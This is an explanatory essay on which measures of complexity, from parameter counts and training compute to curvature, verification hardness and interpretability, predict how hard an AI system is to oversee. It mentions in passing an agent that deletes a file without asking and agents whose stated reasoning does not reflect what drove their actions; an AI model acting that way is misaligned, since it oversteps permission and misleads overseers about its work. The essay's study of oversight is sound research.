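# Which kind of complexity makes an AI system hard to oversee

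## What an overseer has to do, and the measures of complexity on offer

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually appoint an overseer to watch it. The overseer may be a person who reads the outputs, a team that audits the logs, or sometimes a second AI system that flags odd behaviour. A recurring claim about this work is that AI systems become harder to control as they become more complex. The *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards agency, says that AI systems and the settings they are used in are frequently complex, which makes failures difficult to detect and respond to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the problem through successive kinds of system. An older system that issued a risk score gave its overseer one number to judge. A chatbot produces long text or code, often with no single right answer to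 compare it with. An agent, which carries out many steps without a person directing each one, produces intermediate actions faster than its user can meaningfully review them.

The history is plausible, but it involves several changes at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty of oversight to superhuman speed, scale, interaction between agents and our limited understanding of how agents reason. Any of these can grow while the others stay the same. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds the paradox that monitoring tools introduced to regain control make the whole system more complex. It also describes the complexity of AI systems as "exponentially increasing", but nobody can judge whether the claim is true until someone specifies which quantity is growing and how to measure "harder to control".

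### Four jobs and how to score them

An overseer has four jobs: predicting what a system will do, checking what it has produced, understanding how it works inside, and correcting it.

An evaluator can score prediction by asking the overseer for probabilities in advance and comparing them with what the system then does. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts. If an overseer gives a 90 per cent chance that a coding agent will ask before deleting a file, and the agent deletes it without asking, the error on that forecast is 0.81. A forecast of 50 per cent would have given an error of 0.25. Agents are difficult to predict because they are designed to find their own steps, and as Mitchell and colleagues point out, no developer can list all the possible sequences beforehand.

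The outcome for checking is the number of faults missed per hour of review. A tester plants a known number of faults in a body of output, gives reviewers a fixed time and counts the faults they fail to report. If the tester plants twenty and a reviewer finds fourteen in two hours, the figure is three. The number of planted faults and the hours have to stay the same across systems, or a reviewer could improve the figure just by taking longer. One reason reviewers miss faults is that they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who assume that an agent's code is correct once it passes its unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each piece of a program.

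Understanding is harder to score, but one workable measure is the share of the system's behaviour that a researcher can explain. The researcher writes down an account of the internals (for example, this group of components detects the language of a text and that group picks the grammar), runs the account as if it were the system, and counts how often its outputs match the system's. An account that always gives the most common answer might match on 50 inputs out of 100, so an account that matches on 70 should get credit only for the matches beyond those 50. Asking the system for an explanation is no substitute, because agents sometimes give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions.

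Correction has the most practical score: how many examples, rounds of feedback or edits it takes before the behaviour changes and stays changed.

"Oversight difficulty" can then mean the effort an overseer needs to do one of these jobs, or the errors that remain after a fixed amount of effort. One job can get harder while another does not. A developer can often train an unwanted behavior out of a network without knowing which part of the network produced it. A user who has watched a system for a year may predict it well and still be unable to change it.

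### Oversight, control and controllability

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which regulations tend to treat as the same thing. It defines control as operational work, done before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Examples are programmed limits and sandboxes (sealed-off spaces that keep a system from doing damage outside). Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. It includes audits, accident reports and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses. Preventing a fault that red-teamers find still requires a means of control, so preventive oversight depends on control. The paper calls the two together "supervision". Mitchell and colleagues use "oversight" for nearly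 all of this, from monitoring to overriding, and the four jobs follow that wider usage.

Separating oversight from control is still useful, because engineers can control a device that no person can oversee in real time. A car's fuel-injection system runs far too fast for a person to watch it and step in, but engineers control it very well by specifying its limits completely and enforcing them in the design. Few people would call the device complex. By contrast, a language model that rewrites parts of a large program may work slowly enough for a person to read along, but even the program's developers often miss the effects of a code change.

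Manheim and Homewood treat detecting failures as the one thing every kind of oversight requires, and detection depends on understanding. They give two reasons why human reviewers miss mistakes. Reviewers are fallible, which a second look can fix, or they lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure, in which case more looking does not help. For the missed-faults score, this means that misses were due to inattention if extra hours of review reduce them, and to a lack of understanding if reviewers miss the same faults on every pass.

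*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without any action, and a person who hopes to win the lottery honestly has no control over that either. Whoever sets the goals needs four things: the ability to set and reset them; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and subsystems whose own goals are sufficiently aligned with the larger ones. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges have lost some control over their own task whether or not anyone can steer the model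 that made the fakes.

Engineers have a much narrower notion of control. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is controllable if some input can drive it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) takes this definition from Rudolf Kalman and illustrates it with a rocket, whose state is its altitude and velocity and whose input is thrust. In a simplified version without gravity, time runs in steps, and at each step altitude rises by the current velocity and velocity changes by the thrust. If the rocket starts at rest on the ground, a thrust of 10 followed by a thrust of −7 gives an altitude of 10 and a velocity of 3 after two steps. Other pairs of thrusts reach every other combination of altitude and velocity, so one input is enough to control both.

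A linear system x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), with n numbers in the state x and an input u, is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This means that the directions in which the input can move the state, directly or through the system's own motion, together span all n dimensions.

Controllability is a yes-or-no property, and a weak one for judging oversight. It leaves out how large or precise the inputs must be, and it doesn't require the system to stay where the input has put it. The toy rocket, for example, is still moving at 3 when it reaches altitude 10. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011) shows that all but a vanishingly rare set of networks with finite-dimensional linear dynamics are controllable with a single input. The paper calls this conclusion mathematically true but neither reasonable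 nor practical for real networks.

An overseer cares about the degree to which they can bring a system's behaviour to what they want and keep it there. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this by replacing a yes-or-no answer with a fraction. It treats a conversation with a language model as the system, the text so far as its state and the user's prompts as the input. In one experiment, the user asks for a story with a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic scorer rates the result, and the user tells the model how far off it was. The researchers then estimate what share of the range can be reached, to within 0.1, from at least nine in ten opening prompts.

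Without examples in the request, none of three small models covered the whole range of formality in five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Even the successful models overshot, although the feedback included both the formality requested and the formality produced. Examples helped the Qwen and Gemma models more than rounds of feedback did, while feedback helped SmolLM more, so the effort needed to correct a model depends on whether one counts examples or rounds of feedback.

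In the same experiment, larger Qwen models were more controllable than smaller ones across a range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, which counts against the claim. Even the 14-billion model was not very controllable. It missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for text of random formality. The tasks are mild, the models are small by current standards, no one had to find a hidden fault, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not carry over to other settings. But if "complex" means large and "control" means this fraction, the claim fails on this task and on two others for which the researchers compared model sizes: writing a string of a given length and writing a sentence with a given average word length.

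### Weights, loss and training

Several measures of complexity concern the inside of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. A network turns one list of numbers, such as an encoded text, into another through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values automatically.

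Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its data. For a language model, this is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 6.6 bits. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with a new batch of text each time.

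If a model had only two weights, we could draw its loss landscape as a map. One weight would run east–west, the other north–south, and the height at each point would be the loss. Training moves the model downhill on this map. With d weights the map has d dimensions, which no one can picture, but slope, valley and curvature keep their meaning.

A toy network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, with data that call for multiplying by 6. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 have different weights but compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for each input. Every pair whose product is 6 has zero loss, and these pairs form a curve. Moving along the curve changes the weights but not the function, while moving off it raises the loss. The weights, the shape of the loss around them and the function are therefore separate objects, and a measure of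 one need not track a measure of another.

### The candidates

The word "complexity" has been ambiguous in other sciences for decades. *Complexity is Just a Word!* mentions a list by Seth Lloyd of MIT of some three dozen ways scientists use it. In *Quantitative Complexity Measures*, Shalizi (2010) sorts measures by whether they count the bits needed to describe a system, the samples needed to learn it, or the operations needed to compute with it. He calls the three kinds pretty much orthogonal, so a high value on one is a poor guide to the others. For example, a pseudo-random number generator takes only a few lines to write down, but someone who sees only its output may never learn the rule.

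Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, list features of complexity rather than reducing it to a single number. These features include the number of elements and interactions, disorder, feedback, adaptive behaviour and memory. They conclude that any measure captures only an aspect of complexity, and they advise asking what each supposed measure actually measures.

*Concept and Definition of Complexity* (Standish, 2008) observes that in everyday use, complexity is related to our ability to understand a system, so that we understand simple systems and not complex ones. If we use the word that way, the claim that complexity makes a system hard to oversee is true by definition, at least for the job of understanding the system, and we learn nothing from it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) finds that "complexity" is often used in AI governance as a synonym for difficulty,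 scale or uncertainty. A candidate measure of complexity is only worth testing if we can compute it without first measuring how hard the oversight was.

The candidates below meet that condition, at least in principle. Effective dimensionality is the number of directions in weight space along which the data determine the weights. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of random directions to which training can be restricted and still reach a set performance. The learning coefficient describes how fast the region of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as the allowed extra loss decreases. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated code. The capability gap is the difference in skill at a task between the system and its overseer.

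| Candidate | What it measures | Unit | Jobs it could bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The weights | A count | Understanding (more parts to account for); correcting |
| Effective dimensionality | The loss around the trained weights | A number of directions | Understanding; correcting |
| Intrinsic dimension | The loss landscape, as training explores it | A number of directions | Correcting (how many numbers a retraining must adjust) |
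| Learning coefficient | The loss around the trained weights | A pure number | Understanding; correcting |
| Description length | The function, or the weights that compute it | Bits, in a stated code | Understanding; predicting |
| Environmental complexity | The situations a system meets, and its interactions with them | A count of situations, or its logarithm in bits; none for feedback | Predicting; checking; correcting |
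| Behavioural complexity | What the system does | Steps or working time for length; bits for unpredictability | Predicting; checking |
| Capability gap | The relation between system and overseer | A difference in score on the same tasks | Checking above all; possibly all four |

The environment row is incomplete because, as Wiesner and Ladyman note, there are measures of feedback's effects but none of feedback itself. Yet feedback and interaction are what many governance writers have in mind when they call a system complex. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* defines a system as complex, rather than merely complicated, if nobody can infer its behaviour from its parts in isolation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that real-time oversight may not be feasible where several AI systems interact.

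The capability gap is the only candidate that measures the overseer as well as the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a research problem how reliably less capable systems can oversee more capable ones. If an expert replaces a novice reviewer, the network's parameter count, loss landscape and description length stay the same, but the number of missed faults may fall by half. The scores for the four jobs all depend on who does them, so a comparison between the other candidates has to hold the overseer fixed.

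## The case for size: parameters and training compute

Size is probably what most people mean when they call one AI model more complex than another. They may mean the parameter count or the training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used to set the weights. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with half as many parameters takes the same number of operations if its developer trains it on twice as much text, so two models can have the same training compute but different parameter counts.

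The main advantage of size for an overseer is that the developer sets the parameter count and compute budget before training starts, whereas most of the other candidate measures require a finished network or a running system. Every weight can contribute to an unwanted behaviour, so a researcher who wants to account for all of them has more to do in a bigger network. In some experiments, larger models also make less consistent errors on hard tasks, which would make them harder to predict. Larger models have generally been more capable, so if a model's output becomes harder to check as its skill grows, size is an early sign of that difficulty too.

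Decent evidence links training compute to capability. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, which left little time for training methods to improve. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, fitted benchmark scores to pre-training compute across these models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as the fit predicted. The fit is informal and covers only one company's models, but it separates compute from other improvements better than a comparison across companies and years would.

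### What the law counts

Legislators have relied on size for similar reasons. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That figure remains in the July 2026 consolidated text (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold by weighing a list of criteria, on which the number of parameters comes first, ahead of training data and compute (*Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

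The Act also uses the fact that size is known early. A provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A notice can therefore arrive while the model is still in training.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Commission guidance on AI agents, also from the AI Act Service Desk, adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it.

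California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to the National Law Review, a state department must review the definitions every year, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue does not measure a model's complexity. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

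Both laws use compute as a proxy for capability and the risks that come with it. This leaves open whether a capable model is also hard to oversee, and compute now predicts capability less reliably than it once did.

### GPT-5 and the weaker link to capability

Earlier GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, according to an estimate in Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on useful tasks such as coding and search. An overseer who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable at those tasks.

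Epoch AI's explanation depends on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adapt it for particular uses, and since about September 2024 this has included new methods for teaching models to reason through problems. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reasoning methods allowed them to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI bases the tenfold figure on limited data and says that it varies with the benchmark.

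GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are only one pair of models, and the estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total spending on compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It also expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than either. But GPT-5 fits a broader pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the models with the most training compute were often not the best ones. Most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

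Over time, smaller models also reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A compute limit set to catch a given capability will therefore miss later models that have it, unless regulators keep lowering the threshold.

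Training compute is also hard to count when a large model writes training text for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The EU recital includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't specify how far back the count should go. Two networks with the same design and number of weights could have different compute totals under the law because their training text came from different sources.

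Size is a rough guide to capability, and a less reliable one than it was in 2023. The argument that a system with more parts takes more work to oversee does not depend on capability, so it needs a separate test.

### Proving that a network meets a requirement

In formal verification, an overseer's workload has an exact definition. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated region. For instance, an engineer might want proof that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never advises "no danger" when another plane is within a certain distance. Ordinary testing cannot prove this, because the region contains too many inputs to try.

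The standard results concern networks built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether such a network meets a requirement is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here a solution is an input that violates the requirement, and running the network once is enough to check it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

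The proof builds logic out of ReLU units. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)) equals 1 if at least one of p, q and r is true, and 0 if all three are false. "Not p" is 1 − p. These expressions can turn any formula made of three-way "or" clauses into a network, with a few extra units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Checking whether some input to the network satisfies every clause then amounts to solving 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-complete since the 1970s. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on 3-SAT too.

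This result describes the worst case. How hard a particular network is to verify depends mainly on its number of unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the region being checked and off for others. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2x − 1). If x ranges from 0.6 to 1, the sum inside runs from 0.2 to 1, so the unit always outputs it unchanged. If x ranges from 0 to 1, the sum runs from −1 to 1, and the unit is unstable. Once the verifier fixes every unstable unit as either on or off, the whole network becomes a linear function, which standard methods check quickly. With k unstable units, there are at most 2ᵏ such cases.

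If a network has a million weights but only 10 units that are unstable on the region of interest, the verifier has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases to check. A network with ten thousand weights and 40 unstable units has up to 2⁴⁰ cases, or about 10¹². If each case takes a second in the large network and a thousandth of a second in the small one, checking the large network takes at most about 17 minutes, while checking the small one could take about 35 years.

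Real verifiers do better than this by ruling out many cases at once. The number of weights still matters, because a bigger network needs more computation per case and has more units that could be unstable. But the number of unstable units predicts the verifier's workload better than the number of weights does. It depends on both the network and the region being checked, so it can increase when the region is widened, even if the weights stay the same. Modern language models add a further difficulty because they mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, and the problem can't be divided into exact cases this way for those functions.

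### Looking inside larger models

Verification covers only requirements that someone can write down exactly. Researchers who want to know how a network produces a behaviour use mechanistic interpretability, which traces the behaviour to particular components. The components responsible for one behaviour form a circuit. In language models, many circuits include attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. To see whether a head matters, a researcher can switch it off (ablation) and measure how much worse the model does.

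In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) used ablation to test the common assumption that circuits spread out and become harder to isolate as models grow. The experiments covered three model sizes in each of two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, each attention head has its own weights for selecting information and passing it on. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share some of these weights. Engineers designed this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, to make models cheaper to run.

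Venkatesh tested the models on three tasks. The first was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, where the answer is "Mary". The second was to predict the next token in a random sequence where token A is followed by token B and A later appears again, so the answer is B. The third was to complete simple facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh switched off the heads whose removal did the most damage, one after another, and counted how many it took to destroy 80 per cent of the performance, so a low count means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads.

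| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 5 | More than 20 (no working circuit) | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

At nearly the same size, 1.4 and 1.5 billion parameters, the count for facts is 50 in one family and 1 in the other. Within Pythia, the count for facts falls and then rises as the models grow. Only the repeated-sequence task gives the standard assumption some support, since there the larger models in both families need at least as many ablations as the smaller ones. (The paper is inconsistent about one entry. Its text gives eight ablations for facts in the smallest Qwen model, while its table of results gives one.)

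Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is. The evidence that size is a poor predictor is stronger than the evidence that grouped attention is the cause. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data and methods. The tests used different facts and differently worded prompts for each family. A fair test would need matched models with and without shared weights.

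The counting also favours Qwen, because ablating one shared component disrupts every head that relies on it. Six such ablations in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in the comparable Pythia model. Qwen's advantage on repeated sequences may therefore come from counting shared components instead of heads. The gap on facts is too wide for that explanation.

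The two larger Qwen models depend on heads in their first layer for both names and facts. Switching off such a head might break something the whole model needs, in which case the failure wouldn't show how the model handles names or facts. The controls can't rule this out because they switched off heads in other layers. A low count shows where the model is fragile, but a researcher would still have to explain what the head computes.

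In an older study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret individual units in nine image-recognition networks, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They showed paid online workers pictures that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. When the examples were natural pictures, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did much worse when the researchers made the choice harder. Units in larger networks were no easier to interpret, and those in the newest designs were slightly harder than those in GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

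These networks are tiny by current standards, but the result helps to distinguish the effort of interpreting each unit from the effort of interpreting all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the effort per unit, while the claim that large models are harder to understand is usually about the total. If each unit takes the same effort to interpret whatever the size of the network, then interpreting all the units takes ten times as long in a network with ten times as many.

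Recent surveys focus mostly on the total work of interpreting a model, and they are pessimistic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that current methods "usually scale poorly with model size". For example, training a more readable substitute for parts of a network can already take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports the same problem with patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal signal with another and observes the effect. It adds that circuits interact, and that working out how they combine is much harder than studying each alone.

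Many methods need much more compute as the number of components grows because they test each possible connection between components separately, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A thousand components have about 500,000 possible pairs, and ten thousand have about 50 million. The paper proposes a search that needs less compute, so the growth depends partly on the method.

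The surveys and the ablation results are compatible, because a larger model can take longer to search even if the circuit stays small. Venkatesh had to score every head in every model, from 144 in the smallest Pythia to 1,024 in the largest. On the names task, the circuit was no more spread out in the largest model than in the smallest, so something other than size determined how much there was to find.

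Architecture doesn't always help either. Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several smaller networks and a router picks a few of them for each input. Such a model can have an enormous number of parameters but use only some of them at a time. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a signal in one layer may cause the router to pick different experts later on, so a researcher cannot easily tell which change affected the output. The many possible routes also give the researcher more to search through. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) gives grouped attention the same interpretability score as ordinary attention, 6 out of 10. The scores are one person's estimates and mostly reflect which tools exist, so they don't refute the ablation results, but they show that grouped attention's advantage is not yet widely accepted.

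According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the field's central open question is whether methods that work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems will scale to frontier models. Barez and colleagues regard the obstacles as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. For now, model size is a reasonable predictor of how much work a full search will take, but it poorly predicts how concentrated a circuit will be.

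### How many inputs it takes to steer a network

Correction is a different job again, and network control theory offers an example. *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), by Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási, gives a rule for how many separate input signals an engineer needs to drive a linear network of connected nodes to any state. The rule uses only the wiring diagram. The first step is to find the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Every node that none of these links points to needs its own input. If there are no such nodes, a single input is enough.

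When ten nodes form a directed chain, all nine links qualify. Only the first node has no qualifying link pointing to it, so the engineer needs one input. When the ten nodes instead form a star, with a hub pointing to the nine others, only one link qualifies because all nine start at the hub. The hub and eight outer nodes then have no qualifying link pointing to them, so the engineer needs nine inputs. Both networks have ten nodes and nine links, so no measure of size could distinguish them.

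The star is hard to control because its outer nodes all receive the same signal. If their values depend only on the hub, they rise and fall in fixed proportion, and the engineer can't move one without moving the rest. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, the source of the single-input result described earlier, Noah Cowan and colleagues objected that real nodes usually have dynamics of their own. For instance, a node's value may fade at its own rate, which amounts to a link from the node to itself. These self-links all qualify under the matching rule, so every node in the star has a qualifying link, and the number of inputs it needs drops from nine to one.

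For example, suppose two outer nodes start at zero. At each step, one keeps half its value, the other keeps nine-tenths, and both add whatever the hub holds. If the hub holds 1 at the first step and −0.5 at the second, the first node ends at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The engineer has used a single input to move one node and return the other to zero. If the two rates were nearly equal, this would take much larger signals, so a network that needs only one input can still be hard to steer in practice.

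None of this carries over directly to language models, which are not linear and which people correct with examples and feedback. The limited evidence on correcting language models gives little support to the idea that larger ones are harder to correct. In Cheng and colleagues' formality experiments, larger Qwen models were easier to steer than smaller ones. Larger pre-trained models also tend to need changes along fewer directions in weight space when developers fine-tune them for a new task.

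## The case for effective dimensionality

Researchers can move a trained network's weights a long way in most directions with almost no change in the loss. Parameter count still counts every weight equally. Effective dimensionality counts only the directions that noticeably change the loss, so it should come closer to measuring how much the network has learned from its data.

A direction here is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once. The toy network from earlier has two weights, a and b, whose product must be 6, but the data determine only one direction.

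### Counting directions by curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises in a given direction near the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape. The Hessian is a square table with one row and one column per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. A program can use this table to calculate a set of perpendicular directions and the curvature along each, called an eigenvalue and written h here.

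Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a formula that David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992:

effective dimensionality = sum of h/(h + α) over all the eigenvalues h

The constant α is positive and sets the scale for what counts as high curvature. A direction with h far above α adds nearly 1 to the total, and one with h far below α adds nearly 0. Suppose a network has five weights and the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0. With α = 1, the five terms are about 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.01 and 0, which sum to about 2.4 out of 5. The total is about 3.5 with α = 0.01 and about 0.6 with α = 100, so it is hard to interpret without knowing α.

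The formula also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose that before we see any data, our uncertainty about the weights has variance 1/α in every direction. In a simple linear model, the data reduce the variance along a direction to 1/(h + α), which removes a fraction h/(h + α) of it. When h and α are both 1, the data remove half of the variance, and the direction counts as half a dimension. For neural networks this is only an approximation.

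Maddox and colleagues trained a small network with 2,181 weights to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. The loss looked constant across the 2,000 flattest directions. They moved the weights along the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the weight vector, and the network still labeled every point as it had before. A move about a hundredth as long in the three steepest directions substantially changed its labels.

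They also widened an image-recognition network step by step. Once the networks were wide enough to fit their training images almost perfectly, the wider ones had more parameters but lower effective dimensionality, and they did better on new images.

Effective dimensionality can differ between networks that compute the same function, which is a serious weakness for comparing systems. If the toy network's loss is the squared error (ab − 6)², the curvature in its one steep direction is 26 at a = 2, b = 3, but 74 at a = 1, b = 6. With α = 10, the effective dimensionality is 0.72 at the first setting and 0.88 at the second. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling or rewriting a network's weights changes the measure. They compare only models with the same parameterisation, which an overseer choosing between two developers' products could not do.

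### Curvature in large language models

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to write out, so researchers estimate the spread of eigenvalues by nudging the weights in chosen directions and recording how the slope changes. The general pattern seen in smaller networks has held up. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern in trained models, with a large mass of eigenvalues near zero and a few far above it, and traces it to hidden symmetries.

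Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended these estimates to OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They found some extremely large negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in that direction, so the model is not at the bottom of a valley for the text they used, although the formula assumes it is. With α = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 would contribute −1 dimension, and an eigenvalue of −1 would mean dividing by zero.

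Granziol and Juarev call their plot only indicative, partly because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on. Switching to a related table, the Gauss–Newton matrix, would avoid negative eigenvalues under the usual language-model loss, but it would change what is being measured, and the result would still depend on α and on the choice of text. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, say that the theoretical basis for estimating effective dimension from the Hessian "remains weak". One reason is that the curvature is the same in a perfectly flat direction as in one where the loss starts to rise only further out.

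### Training with only a few adjustable numbers

Researchers measure intrinsic dimension, which is often confused with effective dimensionality, by training a network under a restriction. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduces it with an example in which a program must choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on, until the last hundred sum to 10. The program has 1,000 numbers to adjust but only ten conditions to meet, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

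For a real network nobody can list the conditions, so Li and colleagues estimate the number by experiment:

1. They set the weights to random starting values and freeze them.
2. They draw k random directions in weight space and freeze those too.
3. They train only k numbers, which say how far to move along each direction.
4. They repeat this with larger k until the network reaches 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary training.

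The smallest k that works is the estimate. The table gives their results for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Network and task | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| LeNet (a network designed for images), digits | 44,426 | 290 |
| Fully connected network, pixels shuffled | 199,210 | 750 |
| LeNet, pixels shuffled | 44,426 | 1,400 |
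| Larger fully connected network, labels shuffled | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image doesn't change the intrinsic dimension for a fully connected network, which doesn't use their arrangement. For LeNet, which uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels, the intrinsic dimension rises almost fivefold. Random labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorise them one by one. Network size had much less effect on the intrinsic dimension, which varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 fully connected networks whose number of weights varied by a factor of 24.1.

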